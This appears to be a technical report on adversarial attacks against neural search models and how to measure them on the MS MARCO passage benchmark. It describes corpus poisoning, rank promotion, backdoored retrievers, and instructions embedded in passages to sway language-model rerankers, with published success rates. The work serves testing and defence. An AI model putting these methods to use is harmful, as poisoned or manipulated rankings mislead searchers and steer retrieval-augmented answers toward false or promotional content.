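# Adversarial attacks on neural information retrieval and the MS MARCO passage benchmark

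## How neural search works and where an attacker can act

Neural information retrieval uses a trained neural network to judge how well a text answers a query. Older systems count shared words, while a neural system compares learned representations of the query and the text, so it can find an answer that shares few words with the query. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a passage, a query or the collection that moves a result up or down the ranking for reasons other than relevance. Researchers often measure these attacks on the MS MARCO passage collection, a public set of about 8.8 million short web passages with queries from Microsoft's Bing search logs.

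### One query through the system

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who asks "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" One sentence in the collection contains the answer: it is about the actor Sala Baker, who played the villain Sauron in the films. The system has to find that sentence among millions of passages, and running the most accurate model on every passage for every query is impractical. Search engineers therefore split the work into two stages. A *retriever* selects tens to a thousand candidates from the whole collection, and a slower, more accurate *reranker* puts them in a better order. The reranker can only order the passages that the retriever selects, so an attacker who wants to promote a passage has to get it through both stages, while one who wants to suppress a passage only has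 to keep it out of the candidate set.

The standard word-matching retriever is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that adds up one term for each query word:

$$\text{BM25}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{\text{tf}(t,p)}{\text{tf}(t,p)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{\text{length}(p)}{\text{average length}}\right)}$$

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and idf is a weight that increases with the word's rarity in the collection. The ratio of lengths lowers the scores of passages that are longer than average. The operator chooses the constants $k_1$ and $b$; Karpukhin and colleagues used 0.9 and 0.4. BM25 uses word counts to compute one number per passage. In the sentence about Baker, "lord" and "rings" add to the score, as they do in every other passage about the films, but "bad" and "guy" add nothing.

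A *dense retriever* replaces the counts with two neural encoders. In DPR, the model of Karpukhin and colleagues, each encoder is a copy of the language model BERT. One encoder turns the query into a vector of 768 numbers, and the other does the same for each passage. The score is the inner product of the two vectors, $\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^\top E_P(p)$. The passage encoder runs over the collection once, offline. At search time the system encodes only the query, and an index returns the passages with the largest inner products. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, DPR placed a passage with the answer in its top 20 for 78.4% of the questions, against 59.1% for BM25. But on SQuAD, whose annotators wrote their questions with the passage in front of them and so reused its words, BM25 did better, at 68.8% against 63.2%.

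A single vector is a coarse summary of a passage. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, keep one vector per token (a word or a piece of a word) on both sides and leave the comparison until search time, a design they call late interaction. For each query token the model looks up the most similar passage token, and the score is the sum of these best matches:

$$S(q,p)=\sum_i \max_j\; E_{q_i}\cdot E_{p_j}$$

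All the vectors have length one, so each query token adds at most 1 to the sum. ColBERT can search a whole collection or rerank another retriever's candidates.

A *cross-encoder* reads the query and passage together instead of using precomputed passage vectors. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019) describes the basic method, which joins them into one input of at most 512 tokens, runs BERT over it, and uses a final layer to compute the probability that the passage is relevant. Every word of the query can then affect how the model represents every word of the passage. The model scores each candidate separately, perhaps a thousand of them from BM25, and sorts them by probability. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) contrasts this design with the "bi-encoder" of dense retrieval and treats the 512-token limit as a difficulty for longer texts. The limit also constrains attackers,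 since edits beyond it have no effect on the score. Researchers still study this design. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) covers cross-encoders that rerank BM25's top 100 passages, including BERT models with 110 and 340 million parameters.

Rerankers built on large language models can take in several passages at once. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) puts a group of numbered passages into one prompt with the query and asks the model to list the numbers in order of relevance, without scores. ChatGPT could not handle 100 passages in one prompt, so the paper ranks BM25's top 100 in overlapping windows of 20, moving up from the bottom of the list in steps of 10. A passage that starts near rank 100 reaches the last of the nine windows only if it finishes in the upper half of each of the previous eight. Because the passages share a prompt, one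 passage's text may also affect where the model ranks the others, whereas in the other neural designs it can change only its own score.

A single formula covers all the models that produce scores. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey of the field, write it as

$$f(q,d)=g\bigl(\psi(q),\,\phi(d),\,\eta(q,d)\bigr)$$

where $\psi$ extracts features from the query alone, $\phi$ from the document alone and $\eta$ from the pair, and $g$ combines them into a score. Dense retrievers usually have no $\eta$. A passage's vector is then the same whatever the query, and an attacker can craft one passage in advance and aim it at thousands of queries. With a cross-encoder, which depends on the pair, an edit that lifts a passage for one query may do nothing for the next.

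### Why a learned score can rise without relevance

Training a dense retriever means lowering a loss over many questions. DPR uses this one:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_j e^{\text{sim}(q,p_j^-)}}$$

The passage $p^+$ answers the question and the passages $p_j^-$ do not. Karpukhin and colleagues used the correct passages for the other questions in the same batch of 128 as negatives, and added passages that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer. All of these passages are ordinary Wikipedia text, so the loss does not directly constrain the score of text that nobody would write. There is a great deal of such text, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than $10^{220}$ strings of fifty tokens. Some of these strings very likely have vectors that point in the same direction as the query vectors.

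The inner product also makes it convenient to aim at many queries together. The average score of a passage $a$ over a set of queries is

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i}E_Q(q_i)^\top E_P(a)=\bar q^{\,\top}E_P(a)$$

where $\bar q$ is the mean of the query vectors, so the attacker has one direction to search for. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, searched for it by swapping tokens under the guidance of the model's gradients. Against Contriever, a retriever whose makers pre-trained it without labelled pairs of questions and passages, one 50-token passage entered the top 20 for 75.2% of MS MARCO test queries that the attack had not used. Against a version of Contriever with further training on MS MARCO, one passage managed 2.4% and fifty managed 34.9%. The weakness is real in both, but its size depends heavily on how the model came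 to be trained, and a single headline figure for "dense retrieval" would hide that.

Cross-encoders have a related problem. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025 journal version) describes a study, Brittle-BERT, which found a small set of recurring words that move irrelevant documents up the ranking and relevant ones down when added to the text.

Spammers were pushing pages above their worth in search rankings before neural search existed, and *Web Spam Taxonomy*, by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, classified their techniques in 2005. The crudest is keyword stuffing, which Google's spam policies describe as filling a page with keywords or numbers to manipulate rankings. Under BM25, each repetition of a query word adds less to a passage's score than the one before. With $k_1=0.9$ and a passage of average length, one occurrence contributes 53% of the maximum possible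 for that word, and ten occurrences contribute 92%. Stuffing also works only if the stuffed words appear in the query. When Zhong and colleagues applied their optimisation to BM25, it produced passages of one word repeated fifty times, and an attack with fifty such passages succeeded on none of the test queries.

A learned score has no such readable ceiling, and text can raise it without the repetition a word-count filter would catch. *Robust Information Retrieval*, a 2024 conference tutorial by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, orders eight ranking models by how much manipulated documents disturbed their results. The results changed least for BM25 and most for DSSM, an early two-encoder network, followed by BERT. The neural model DRMM held up better than RankSVM, a learned ranker without a neural network, so the order does not split cleanly into neural and non-neural models. The comparison used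 a collection of only 1,279 documents and 31 queries.

### Four questions about the attacker

A claim that someone broke a search model is hard to judge without knowing what the attacker could do. Before running any tests, a tester should write down what the attacker can change, what they know, whom they target and what they want.

An attacker may be able to add new passages to the collection, edit a passage they own, or alter the query. *Corpus poisoning* adds adversarial passages so that the retriever returns them for many queries. A *rank promotion attack* edits one chosen passage, the *target passage*, so that it rises in the results for one query. A *query perturbation* is a change that keeps the query's meaning, such as a typo or a paraphrase, and is often not malicious. A description of the attacker also needs to state how much they can change. Zhong and colleagues injected at most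 500 passages, less than 0.02% of a collection of 2.6 million. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that studies generally keep the number of adversarial documents within 10% of the original number. For MS MARCO, 10% would be 880,000 passages, more than a forum user would realistically post.

Attackers differ in what they know about the *victim model*, the retriever or reranker under attack. A *white-box* attacker can read its weights and gradients. A *black-box* attacker sees at most its outputs, and the amount of feedback varies widely. An attacker who receives exact scores can tell that an edit helped even when the rank stayed the same. One who reads an ordinary results page sees only the order, and one who can post text but never search gets no feedback. The language-model reranker described above produces only an order, so even its operator has no scores.

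Rankings alone can still be enough to build a *surrogate model*, a model that the attacker owns and uses as a stand-in for the victim. The tutorial by Liu and colleagues gives the procedure. The attacker sends many queries to the victim, treats the top $k$ results of each list as relevant ($d^+$) and the rest as irrelevant ($d^-$), and trains the surrogate $\tilde f$ to keep the two groups apart by a margin $m$:

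$$L=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\max\bigl(0,\;m-\tilde f(q,d^+)+\tilde f(q,d^-)\bigr)$$

The attacker can then compute gradients on the surrogate and try the resulting text on the victim. On MS MARCO, the tutorial reports that PRADA, a word-substitution attack on rerankers, succeeded 94.4% of the time with the victim's own gradients and 91.4% through a surrogate. Success here means that the target passage rose at all in the ranking for its query. For MCARA, an attack that lifts passages into a dense retriever's candidate set, the corresponding rates were 71.1% and 69.9%.

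Zhong and colleagues found almost the opposite: passages they optimised on one retriever worked against a closely related one on fewer than 0.5% of queries, and never against models from other families. The two results can both be right, because Zhong and colleagues reused their passages on other models without trying to imitate them, whereas the tutorial's surrogates were trained on the victim model's rankings. It is also much easier to raise one passage for one query than to get into the top 20 for queries in general. A paper that reports black-box success should therefore state how many queries the attacker sent to the victim model.

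An attack can target a single query, a group of queries on one topic, or every query that users may send. The tutorial argues for targeting a topic because a site owner usually wants to rank well across related searches, such as "How to treat diabetes?" and "Diabetes drugs". This makes the attack harder, because one perturbation has to work for queries whose wordings favor different changes.

An attacker may want to promote a passage, demote a rival's, degrade the results in general, or cause a false answer. The last goal applies to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers a question from passages that a search system retrieves. Specific goals are harder to achieve. When Zhong and colleagues forced each adversarial passage to open with a fixed piece of misinformation, the success rate of a single passage against Contriever on Natural Questions fell from 84.2% to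 11.7%. With ten passages, it fell from 98.1% to 59.6%.

The table gives typical answers for each family of attack; individual papers depart from them.

| Family of attack | Can change | Knows | Targets | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus poisoning | Adds passages | Usually the weights | All queries or a topic | General damage, or exposure for a message |
| Corpus poisoning of a RAG system | Adds passages | Anything from weights to nothing | One question or a topic | A false answer |
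| Rank promotion against a retriever | Edits an owned passage outside the candidate set | Weights, or rankings through a surrogate | One query, sometimes a topic | Entry into the candidate set |
| Rank promotion against a reranker | Edits an owned passage among the candidates | Weights, scores, or rankings through a surrogate | One query, sometimes a topic | A higher rank |
| Instructions embedded for a language-model reranker | Edits an owned passage | Often only the type of model | Any query that brings the passage into the prompt | A higher rank |
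| Query perturbation | Alters the query | Often nothing | The altered queries | General damage, or nothing at all |
| Backdoor | Adds training examples | Some access to the training data | Queries that contain a trigger | Promotion of the attacker's passages |

Backdoor attacks are the only family in the table that changes the model. Corpus poisoning leaves the retriever unchanged, so an operator can undo the attack by finding and deleting the bad passages. Poisoned training data alters the retriever's weights, and the alteration remains after the data is deleted. The survey describes one such attack, in which the retriever works normally on clean queries but returns the attacker's passages when a user makes a grammatical mistake. Other papers may use "corpus poisoning" more broadly than this report does. The survey's heading "corpus poison attack", for example, also includes MCARA, which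 this report classifies as rank promotion because it edits an existing document for a specific query.

### The formal definition of robustness

The survey states the attacker's aim for one query $q$ and one document $d$ as a choice of perturbation $p$:

$$\max_p\;\bigl(K-\pi_f(q,d\oplus p)+\lambda\,\text{Sim}(d,d\oplus p)\bigr)$$

$\pi_f$ is the rank that the model $f$ assigns to the edited document $d\oplus p$, and $K$ is the number of top results that matter. Sim measures how close the edited text stays to the original, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily departures from the original are penalized. This objective describes rank promotion. The Sim term does not apply to corpus poisoning, because the new passage has no original to resemble.

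For the defender, Liu and colleagues call a model $\delta$-robust against adversarial examples if

$$\bigl|R_M(f;D_{\text{test}},K)-R_M(f;D'_{\text{test}},K)\bigr|\le\delta,\qquad D'_{\text{test}}=D_{\text{test}}\cup D_{\text{adv}}$$

$R_M$ is a measure $M$ of ranking quality in the top $K$, averaged over the test queries, and $D_{\text{adv}}$ is the set of adversarial documents. Ranking quality must not change by more than $\delta$ after the attacker adds these documents. According to the survey, the threshold $\delta$ depends on the application.

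The definition fits an attacker who wants to cause general damage, but it fits poorly when the attacker wants to promote a passage. Suppose $M$ is the reciprocal rank of the relevant passage: 1 if that passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second. An attacker who places spam at rank 2 of every list, directly beneath a correct first result, leaves $R_M$ unchanged, and the model passes with $\delta=0$. An attacker who ruins the results for a single query among the 6,980 in the MS MARCO development set moves the average by at most 0.00014. To detect such attacks, a tester has to record the adversarial passage's rank or examine the targeted query separately.

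Robustness to new domains uses the same inequality, but the second dataset comes from a different distribution, such as a patent library for a model trained on web text, and nobody chose its documents to hurt the model. An experiment can involve both kinds of change. Zhong and colleagues used MS MARCO queries to craft fifty passages against Contriever, added them to a collection of financial questions and answers, and reached the top 20 for 96.8% of its queries. That figure measures how well the attack transfers to a new domain, not how well Contriever searches financial text without an attack.

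### An editor on an open wiki

Suppose an operator runs search over a wiki that anyone can edit, using a dense retriever to fetch 100 passages and a cross-encoder to rerank them. An editor wants readers who ask about diabetes treatment to see a product mentioned. She can add text to articles but sees only the search results. Such an attacker is realistic. Zhong and colleagues name Wikipedia and Reddit as places where corpus poisoning could happen, and the survey cites MAWSEO, a study of wiki revisions that raise an article's rank, escape vandalism detection and show readers promotional content without alarming them.

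What an attacker can change by editing an article depends on how the operator splits it into passages. Karpukhin and colleagues cut Wikipedia into separate blocks of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each. Under that scheme, a new 40-word paragraph shares one or two blocks with other people's text. It also shifts every later block boundary by 40 words, which alters passages the attacker never meant to touch. A test that injects ready-made passages into the index would miss these effects. The tester should run the edited article through the operator's own splitter and cap the number of edits at a level a volunteer patrol might overlook, say five.

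The attacker sees only rankings, so she cannot compute gradients on the victim model. She can train a surrogate on result lists, but these show the order after reranking, so the surrogate learns the combined behavior of the retriever and the cross-encoder, and little about passages that never appear in the results. She can also edit a passage, wait for the index to update and check the new ranking, but this is slow and the page history records each edit. She targets a topic, so the tester needs some diabetes queries for crafting the edits and others held out for measurement. She wants to move passages into the top ten using prose that a patroller would leave alone.

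Neither of the high success rates above applies to her situation. The 75.2% against Contriever came from an attacker who had the model's weights and could post gibberish. The 91.4% through a surrogate counts any rise in rank as a success, even one from 97 to 90. A test of her situation would allow five fluent edits and a fixed number of searches, perhaps a thousand, and would measure the share of held-out diabetes queries for which her paragraph enters the top ten.

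## Preparing the MS MARCO passage collection as a testbed

MS MARCO began as a dataset for reading comprehension, the task of answering a question from a given text, and Microsoft later adapted it for search. To build it, Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (*MS MARCO*, 2016) sampled queries from Bing's logs and kept those that an automatic classifier recognized as questions. Bing retrieved web documents for each question, and software extracted about ten short passages from them. A human editor read the passages, wrote an answer and marked the passages they had used. This produced 1,010,916 questions, with passages from 3,563,535 web documents.

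In October 2018, Microsoft released files for ranking. It pooled the passages for all the questions into one collection to search and turned the editors' marks into relevance labels. The editors had needed only enough text to write an answer. They did not have to mark every passage that contained it, and for each question they saw only about ten of the 8.8 million passages. The labels are therefore *sparse*, with about one passage marked per query and most relevant passages unmarked. Bajaj and colleagues describe the annotation as incomplete.

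The queries are real and messy, such as "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada". About 53% ask for a description and 26% for a number. A request for a description usually has many acceptable answers on the web, so a single label is a poor fit for these queries.

### Sizes, versions and terms of use

The file sizes in the table below come from Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track*; the size of the evaluation set comes from Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*; and the average lengths come from Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*.

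| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| Passages | 8,841,823 |
| Training queries | 502,939, with 532,761 labels |
| Development queries | 6,980, with 7,437 labels |
| Evaluation queries | 6,837, with private labels |
| Average query | about 6 words |
| Average passage | about 56 words |

The development set averages 1.07 labels per query, which papers usually round to 1.1. Arabzadeh and colleagues count 6,590 queries (94%) with exactly one label and none with more than four. Testers should check the number of queries in their downloaded file, because *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) lists a validation file with 12,665 queries instead of 6,980.

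The short passages simplify attack tests. A 56-word passage fits easily within a cross-encoder's 512-token limit, so no edits are truncated and testers do not need to split documents. A 50-token adversarial passage also does not stand out by its length.

The "v2.1" that Bajaj and colleagues mention is a 2018 release of the question-answering data. Version 2 of the passage collection is a different set of about 138 million passages, which the organizers introduced for the 2021 TREC track. *PASH at TREC 2021 Deep Learning Track* (2022) reports 477 test questions for that year. Attack research still uses version 1, and papers should state the version because it affects what a given attack budget means. Fifty injected passages make up 0.0006% of version 1 and 0.00004% of version 2, where they also compete with about sixteen times as many ordinary passages.

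Microsoft offers the data free for non-commercial research. A company that wants to test its own product on MS MARCO should read the current terms first.

Microsoft also ran a public leaderboard that ranked systems by MRR@10, the mean reciprocal rank of the first labelled passage, where a query scores 0 if the top ten contain no labelled passage. According to Arabzadeh and colleagues, the first official baseline scored 0.165 on the development queries in November 2018. An entry that combined a reranker with the dense retriever from *RocketQA*, by Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), scored 0.426 and held first place until July 2021. The retriever alone scored about 0.370. The leaderboard is not very useful for testing attacks, because its entries rank the unmodified collection and its evaluation labels are private. Attack researchers instead use the development queries, whose labels are public.

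### Why attack researchers chose it

MS MARCO is a useful testbed partly because of its size. Its 8.8 million passages are enough to give an injected passage real competition, but one well-equipped server can still index them.

Many public models have also been trained on it, so a researcher can download a victim model that already works well on the test queries. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) uses three such cross-encoders, mainly a small one called MiniLM. It also tests whether the attack transfers to a general embedding model and a language-model reranker. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the version of Contriever that was harder to poison than the original had also been trained on MS MARCO.

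The third attraction is that a shared collection makes results easier to compare, though it does not guarantee that they are comparable. Bigdeli and colleagues ran six earlier attacks with their official code against the same victim model and targets as their own method, so those results can be compared. Two papers that each drew 1,000 development queries at random, but chose targets by different rules and attacked different models, share little beyond the passages. Publishing the query and passage identifiers takes little effort and lets other researchers repeat the test.

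### The TREC queries and how many have judgments

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is an evaluation exercise run by NIST, the US standards institute. In 2019 and 2020 its Deep Learning track used the MS MARCO passages with new test queries, and NIST assessors judged far more passages for each query than the original editors had. They used four grades:

- 3, perfectly relevant: the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.
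- 2, highly relevant: it has some answer, but the answer may be unclear or surrounded by other material.
- 1, related: it is on the topic but does not answer the query.
- 0, irrelevant.

For binary measures, only grades 2 and 3 count as relevant. Counting grade 1 as relevant will produce results that do not match the official ones. The track's main measure, nDCG@10, uses all four grades and gives more credit for good passages ranked near the top.

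The 2019 and 2020 sets each have 200 queries, but most of them have no NIST judgments. For 2019, Craswell and colleagues report that 52 queries entered judging and 43 were kept, with 9,260 judgments. For 2020, the figures are 54 queries and 11,386 judgments. Bigdeli and colleagues test on all 200 queries from each year. They can measure whether a passage moved up for every query, but they cannot use NIST judgments to check whether the higher rank was warranted for 157 of the 2019 queries and 146 of the 2020 queries.

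The judged queries are not a random sample either. In 2019 NIST considered only queries of medium difficulty, for which the median submitted document ranking had a reciprocal rank above 0 and at most 0.5 under the sparse labels. Assessors first judged the top ten passages from every submission. Then HiCAL, a program that learns from the judgments so far, proposed 100 more passages that seemed likely to be relevant. If many of these were relevant, judging continued. NIST dropped queries with fewer than three relevant passages. It also dropped queries for which more than 60% of the judged passages were relevant, because many other relevant passages probably hadn't been found.

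The judged sets are small, so it matters which queries a published percentage is based on. Li and colleagues list 6,980 test queries for MS MARCO, but the five success rates they report from single runs with fifty injected passages (97.7, 95.3, 25.6, 11.6 and 4.7%) very probably come from the 43 judged queries of 2019. All five are multiples of 1/43 after rounding, which is true of only 44 of the 1,001 possible percentages with one decimal. With 43 queries, one query changes the rate by 2.3 points, and a measured rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 15 points either way, compared with about 3 points for 1,000 queries.

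### Setting up the test

The steps below suit an attack on a reranker, with notes for a test of a dense retriever.

1. Index the collection. BM25 needs a word index. A dense retriever with 768 numbers per passage needs about 27 gigabytes for the vectors, at four bytes per number. Use exact search if memory allows, as Qu and colleagues did. An approximate index can miss a passage that belongs in the top results, and the tester may then mistake an indexing error for a failed attack.

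2. Confirm the victim's clean score on the full development set before attacking anything. Besides the MRR@10 figures above, Arabzadeh and colleagues give 0.390 for BM25 followed by two BERT rerankers. Compare a retriever tested alone with the score of a retriever alone, since a reranker raises the figure. On the 2019 TREC queries, BM25 with default settings had an nDCG@10 of 0.506 and the best submission 0.765. A score far below the model's published one usually means that something is wrong with the set-up. Some retrievers, for example, expect the word "query:" or "passage:" before each text. A successful attack on a badly configured model says little about the model.

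3. Retrieve 1,000 candidates per query with BM25 and save the list. BM25's settings affect which passages get in, so record them, or use the candidate lists that the TREC organizers supplied. BM25 also leaves out some good passages. In 2019 the best submission collected 20.7% more graded relevance in its own top 1,000 than the supplied lists contained. For a dense retriever, skip this step and search the whole collection, since otherwise BM25 has already decided which passages the victim can find.

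4. Rerank the candidates and save every score. For 1,000 queries this means scoring a million pairs of query and passage, but only once. A cross-encoder scores each passage separately, so after an edit the tester rescores one passage and counts how many saved scores are higher. The same shortcut works for a dense retriever: an injected passage enters the top 20 if its score beats the saved score at rank 20. Language-model rerankers that read several passages together need a fresh run for every edit.

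5. Sample the queries and divide them at once into a group for developing the attack and a group for testing it. Any query that helped to train an attack model, tune a setting or optimize a passage belongs in the first group. For corpus poisoning, Li and colleagues craft their passages on the training queries and measure success on held-out test queries.

6. Choose the target passages from the clean ranking. Bigdeli and colleagues take ten per query: one from each block of ten ranks between 51 and 100, and the five at ranks 996 to 1,000. They call the two groups Easy-5 and Hard-5. Even the second group consists of passages that BM25 placed in its top 1,000, so they usually share words with the query.

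7. Store the edited text under a new identifier, next to the original. Scoring scripts look up labels by identifier. If the edited passage keeps the old one, it inherits the original's label, even when the edit has changed what the passage says.

The order of operations in step 5 matters, as an experiment by Bigdeli and colleagues shows. They generated attack sentences for 1,000 random development queries, then kept the examples that moved a target from ranks 51 to 100 into the top ten, or from the bottom group into the top fifty. At least one example passed this filter for 875 queries. They trained their attack model on 800 of those and tested it on the remaining 200 of the original 1,000, of which 75 had passed the filter and 125 had failed.

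The training and test queries do not overlap. But queries on which the first attempt failed make up 62.5% of the test group, compared with 12.5% of the original sample, so the test group is probably harder to attack than development queries in general. Attacks can still be usefully compared on the same 200 queries, but their absolute success rates do not estimate the rate on a random query. Splitting the queries first and filtering only the training group would have avoided this problem.

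### Targets that may already be relevant

Researchers testing rank promotion normally assume that the target passage should not rank highly. When labels are sparse, they often have no evidence for this, because a missing label only means that no editor marked the passage as relevant.

Arabzadeh and colleagues tested how reliable the labels are. They ran a system combining BM25 and two BERT rerankers on all 6,980 development queries, and it ranked the labelled passage first for 1,868 of them. For the other 5,112, crowd workers compared the labelled passage with the system's top passage side by side, without knowing which was which, and picked the one that better answered the question. They preferred the system's passage in 58.6% of cases. A ranker that always put the labelled passage first would have a perfect MRR, yet searchers would like its first result less often than that of a system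 from 2019 or 2020.

This evidence is noisy because workers judged each pair only once, and when the system and the label agreed, a third of the workers preferred the passage that the system had ranked second. So the study may not prove that the system's choices were better than the labelled passages. But an attack test depends only on the weaker claim that unlabelled passages near the top of the ranking are often good answers, which the results support well.

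Qu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by hand: they examined unlabelled passages that their retriever ranked highly and judged 70% of them to be relevant. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked at the training set, where developers routinely treat highly ranked unlabelled passages as wrong answers. They screened up to 25 such passages per query with GPT-4o-mini and passed the suspected errors to the stronger GPT-4o. They write that up to 56% of the MS MARCO training examples contain at least one relevant passage marked as wrong, but the counts in their table (326,301 out of 485,823) give 67%. Both checks cover only highly ranked passages, so they do not give a rate for ranks 51 to 100.

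The benchmark's makers have responded to this criticism. In a perspective paper that Arabzadeh and colleagues summarize, Craswell and co-authors accept that a model could learn quirks of the sparse labels and that its apparent gains could vanish under different judgments. They point to the TREC track, where assessors judged many more passages. The 2019 overview found that systems that did well under the sparse labels generally did well under NIST's too, and concluded that leaderboard results are "at least somewhat indicative" of results with fuller judging. The agreement is weaker among the top systems. The leaderboard's best system ranked lower under the TREC labels, and when Arabzadeh and colleagues replaced the labels for 500 queries with the passages crowd workers preferred, the system that had ranked third among those they had obtained moved to first.

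The makers' reply holds for comparing whole systems, because errors in the labels affect all systems and partly cancel out over thousands of queries. An attack test involves one passage and one query, so label errors don't cancel out. Even a single system's score over many queries can depend heavily on the labels. The best submission of 2019 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.46 with the sparse labels and 0.93 with NIST's.

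NIST's counts also show why it is risky to assume that targets taken from ranks 51 to 100 are irrelevant. The 43 judged queries of 2019 have 2,501 relevant passages in total, with a mean of 58 per query and a median of 28. Fourteen queries have more than 50, and eleven of those have at least 100. A perfect ranking of the collection would fill every position from 51 to 100 with relevant passages for those eleven queries, and 29% of those positions over all 43. A real ranker places some relevant passages too low and some irrelevant ones too high, and it works from an incomplete candidate list. Its share could therefore be higher or lower, but there is no reason to expect it to be close to zero.

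One crowd worker compared two passages for the query "what are the steps to a waltz dance". The labelled passage refers to a diagram that the reader cannot see and gives steps only for the leader. The worker preferred the unlabelled passage, which explains the box step. Suppose a reranker had placed that passage at rank 76, and an attacker then raised it to rank 5 by adding a sentence. Most papers would record a successful attack, although the searcher now sees a better answer. The attacker did manipulate the score, which is worth knowing, but this is not evidence that the manipulation harmed the results.

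Corpus poisoning with meaningless text mostly avoids this problem, because a string of unrelated tokens doesn't answer any query. For rank promotion, the tester needs targets that someone has judged irrelevant. The simplest source is the judged TREC queries. In 2019, NIST assessors gave 6,759 passages a grade of 0 or 1, about 157 per query. Many of these are near misses that a submission or HiCAL had retrieved, so they are hard examples of passages that a reranker should rank low. A tester can select the ones that the victim ranks between 51 and 100 and report grades 0 and 1 separately, since raising an on-topic passage does less damage than raising an irrelevant one.

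The TREC sets have fewer than a hundred judged queries across the two years, so a larger test also needs development queries, whose target passages still have to be judged. A language model can do the first screening, but the choice of model matters. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with human assessors on 670 pairs and found that GPT-4o agreed with the assessors considerably more often. The judge should be a different model from the victim, and it should read the passage as it was before the attack, since text that misleads a reranker may also mislead the judge.

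A person should then read a sample of the edited passages, because an edit can make an irrelevant passage relevant. Bigdeli and colleagues do not allow the sentences they add to contain the query or answer it directly. Without such a rule, an attacker could raise a passage's rank by adding the correct answer, and the higher rank would be correct.

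## Choosing and computing the measure of success

After running the attack, a tester has a clean ranking and an attacked ranking for each query. Papers usually reduce the two rankings to one percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). Papers use the term for at least four different measures: whether an adversarial passage appears near the top, whether a chosen passage rises, whether the results as a whole get worse, and whether a language model that reads the results changes its answer. The same attack can score near 100% on one of these and near zero on another, so the tester should choose the measure that matches the attacker's aim before running anything.

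### Appearance rate

Let $A$ be the injected passages in a corpus poisoning attack and $C$ the original collection. The appearance rate at $k$ is the share of test queries $Q$ with at least one adversarial passage in the top $k$ results:

$$\text{Appearance@}k=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbb{1}\bigl[A\cap\text{Top}_k(q;\,C\cup A)\neq\emptyset\bigr]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Zhong and colleagues call this quantity the top-$k$ attack success rate and use $k=20$. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, call it appeared@k and mostly use $k=10$, about one page of search results. The rate never falls as $k$ increases, so rates at $k=10$ and $k=20$ are not comparable.

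This measure fits an attacker who wants exposure. It also fits the retrieval half of an attack on a RAG system, where $k$ should equal the number of passages that the language model receives. Its weakness is that each query counts only once, so one adversarial passage at rank 10 scores the same as ten that fill the top 10.

The meaning of the percentage also depends on how the attacker used the queries. When Ben-Tov and Sharif attack single known queries, they make one passage for each, so the percentage is the share of separate attacks that worked. In their attacks on a topic, or on queries in general, the same few passages have to work for queries the attacker has never seen.

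### Rank promotion

For a rank promotion attack the thing to count is a pair of one query and one target passage. Let $r_i$ be the rank of target $i$ before the attack and $r'_i$ its rank afterwards, with rank 1 at the top. Over $n$ pairs:

$$\text{Share that rise}=\frac1n\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[r'_i<r_i]\qquad \text{Top-}k\text{ rate}=\frac1n\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[r'_i\le k]\qquad \text{Boost}=\frac1n\sum_{i}(r_i-r'_i)$$

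To compute $r'_i$, the tester replaces the original passage in the list with the edited one. It is worth checking that the code counts ranks from 1, because Bigdeli and colleagues' formula gives the best passage rank 0. Taken literally, "rank at most 10" would then include eleven positions.

Suppose an attack moves five targets as follows.

| Rank before | Rank after | Gain | Rises | In top 50 | In top 10 |
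|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 48 | 7 | yes | yes | no |
| 63 | 60 | 3 | yes | no | no |
| 78 | 9 | 69 | yes | yes | yes |
| 84 | 90 | −6 | no | no | no |
| 97 | 95 | 2 | yes | no | no |

The share of targets that rise is 80%, the top-50 rate is 40%, the top-10 rate is 20% and the boost is 75/5 = 15. An abstract could truthfully report that 80% of the targets rose and that the average gain over all targets was 15 ranks, or that four targets in five stayed off the first page. One passage accounts for almost all of the boost. The other four gained 1.5 ranks on average, and the median gain is 3.

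Published results also depend on the measure. Bigdeli and colleagues ran the word-substitution attack PRADA on targets from the very bottom of 1,000 candidates. The attack raised 74.3% of the targets, and the average gain over all targets was 76 ranks, but none reached the top 50. The share of passages that rise and the average change in rank can also conflict. *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) reports an inserted phrase that improved the mean rank by 9.0 places although only 48% of the passages rose.

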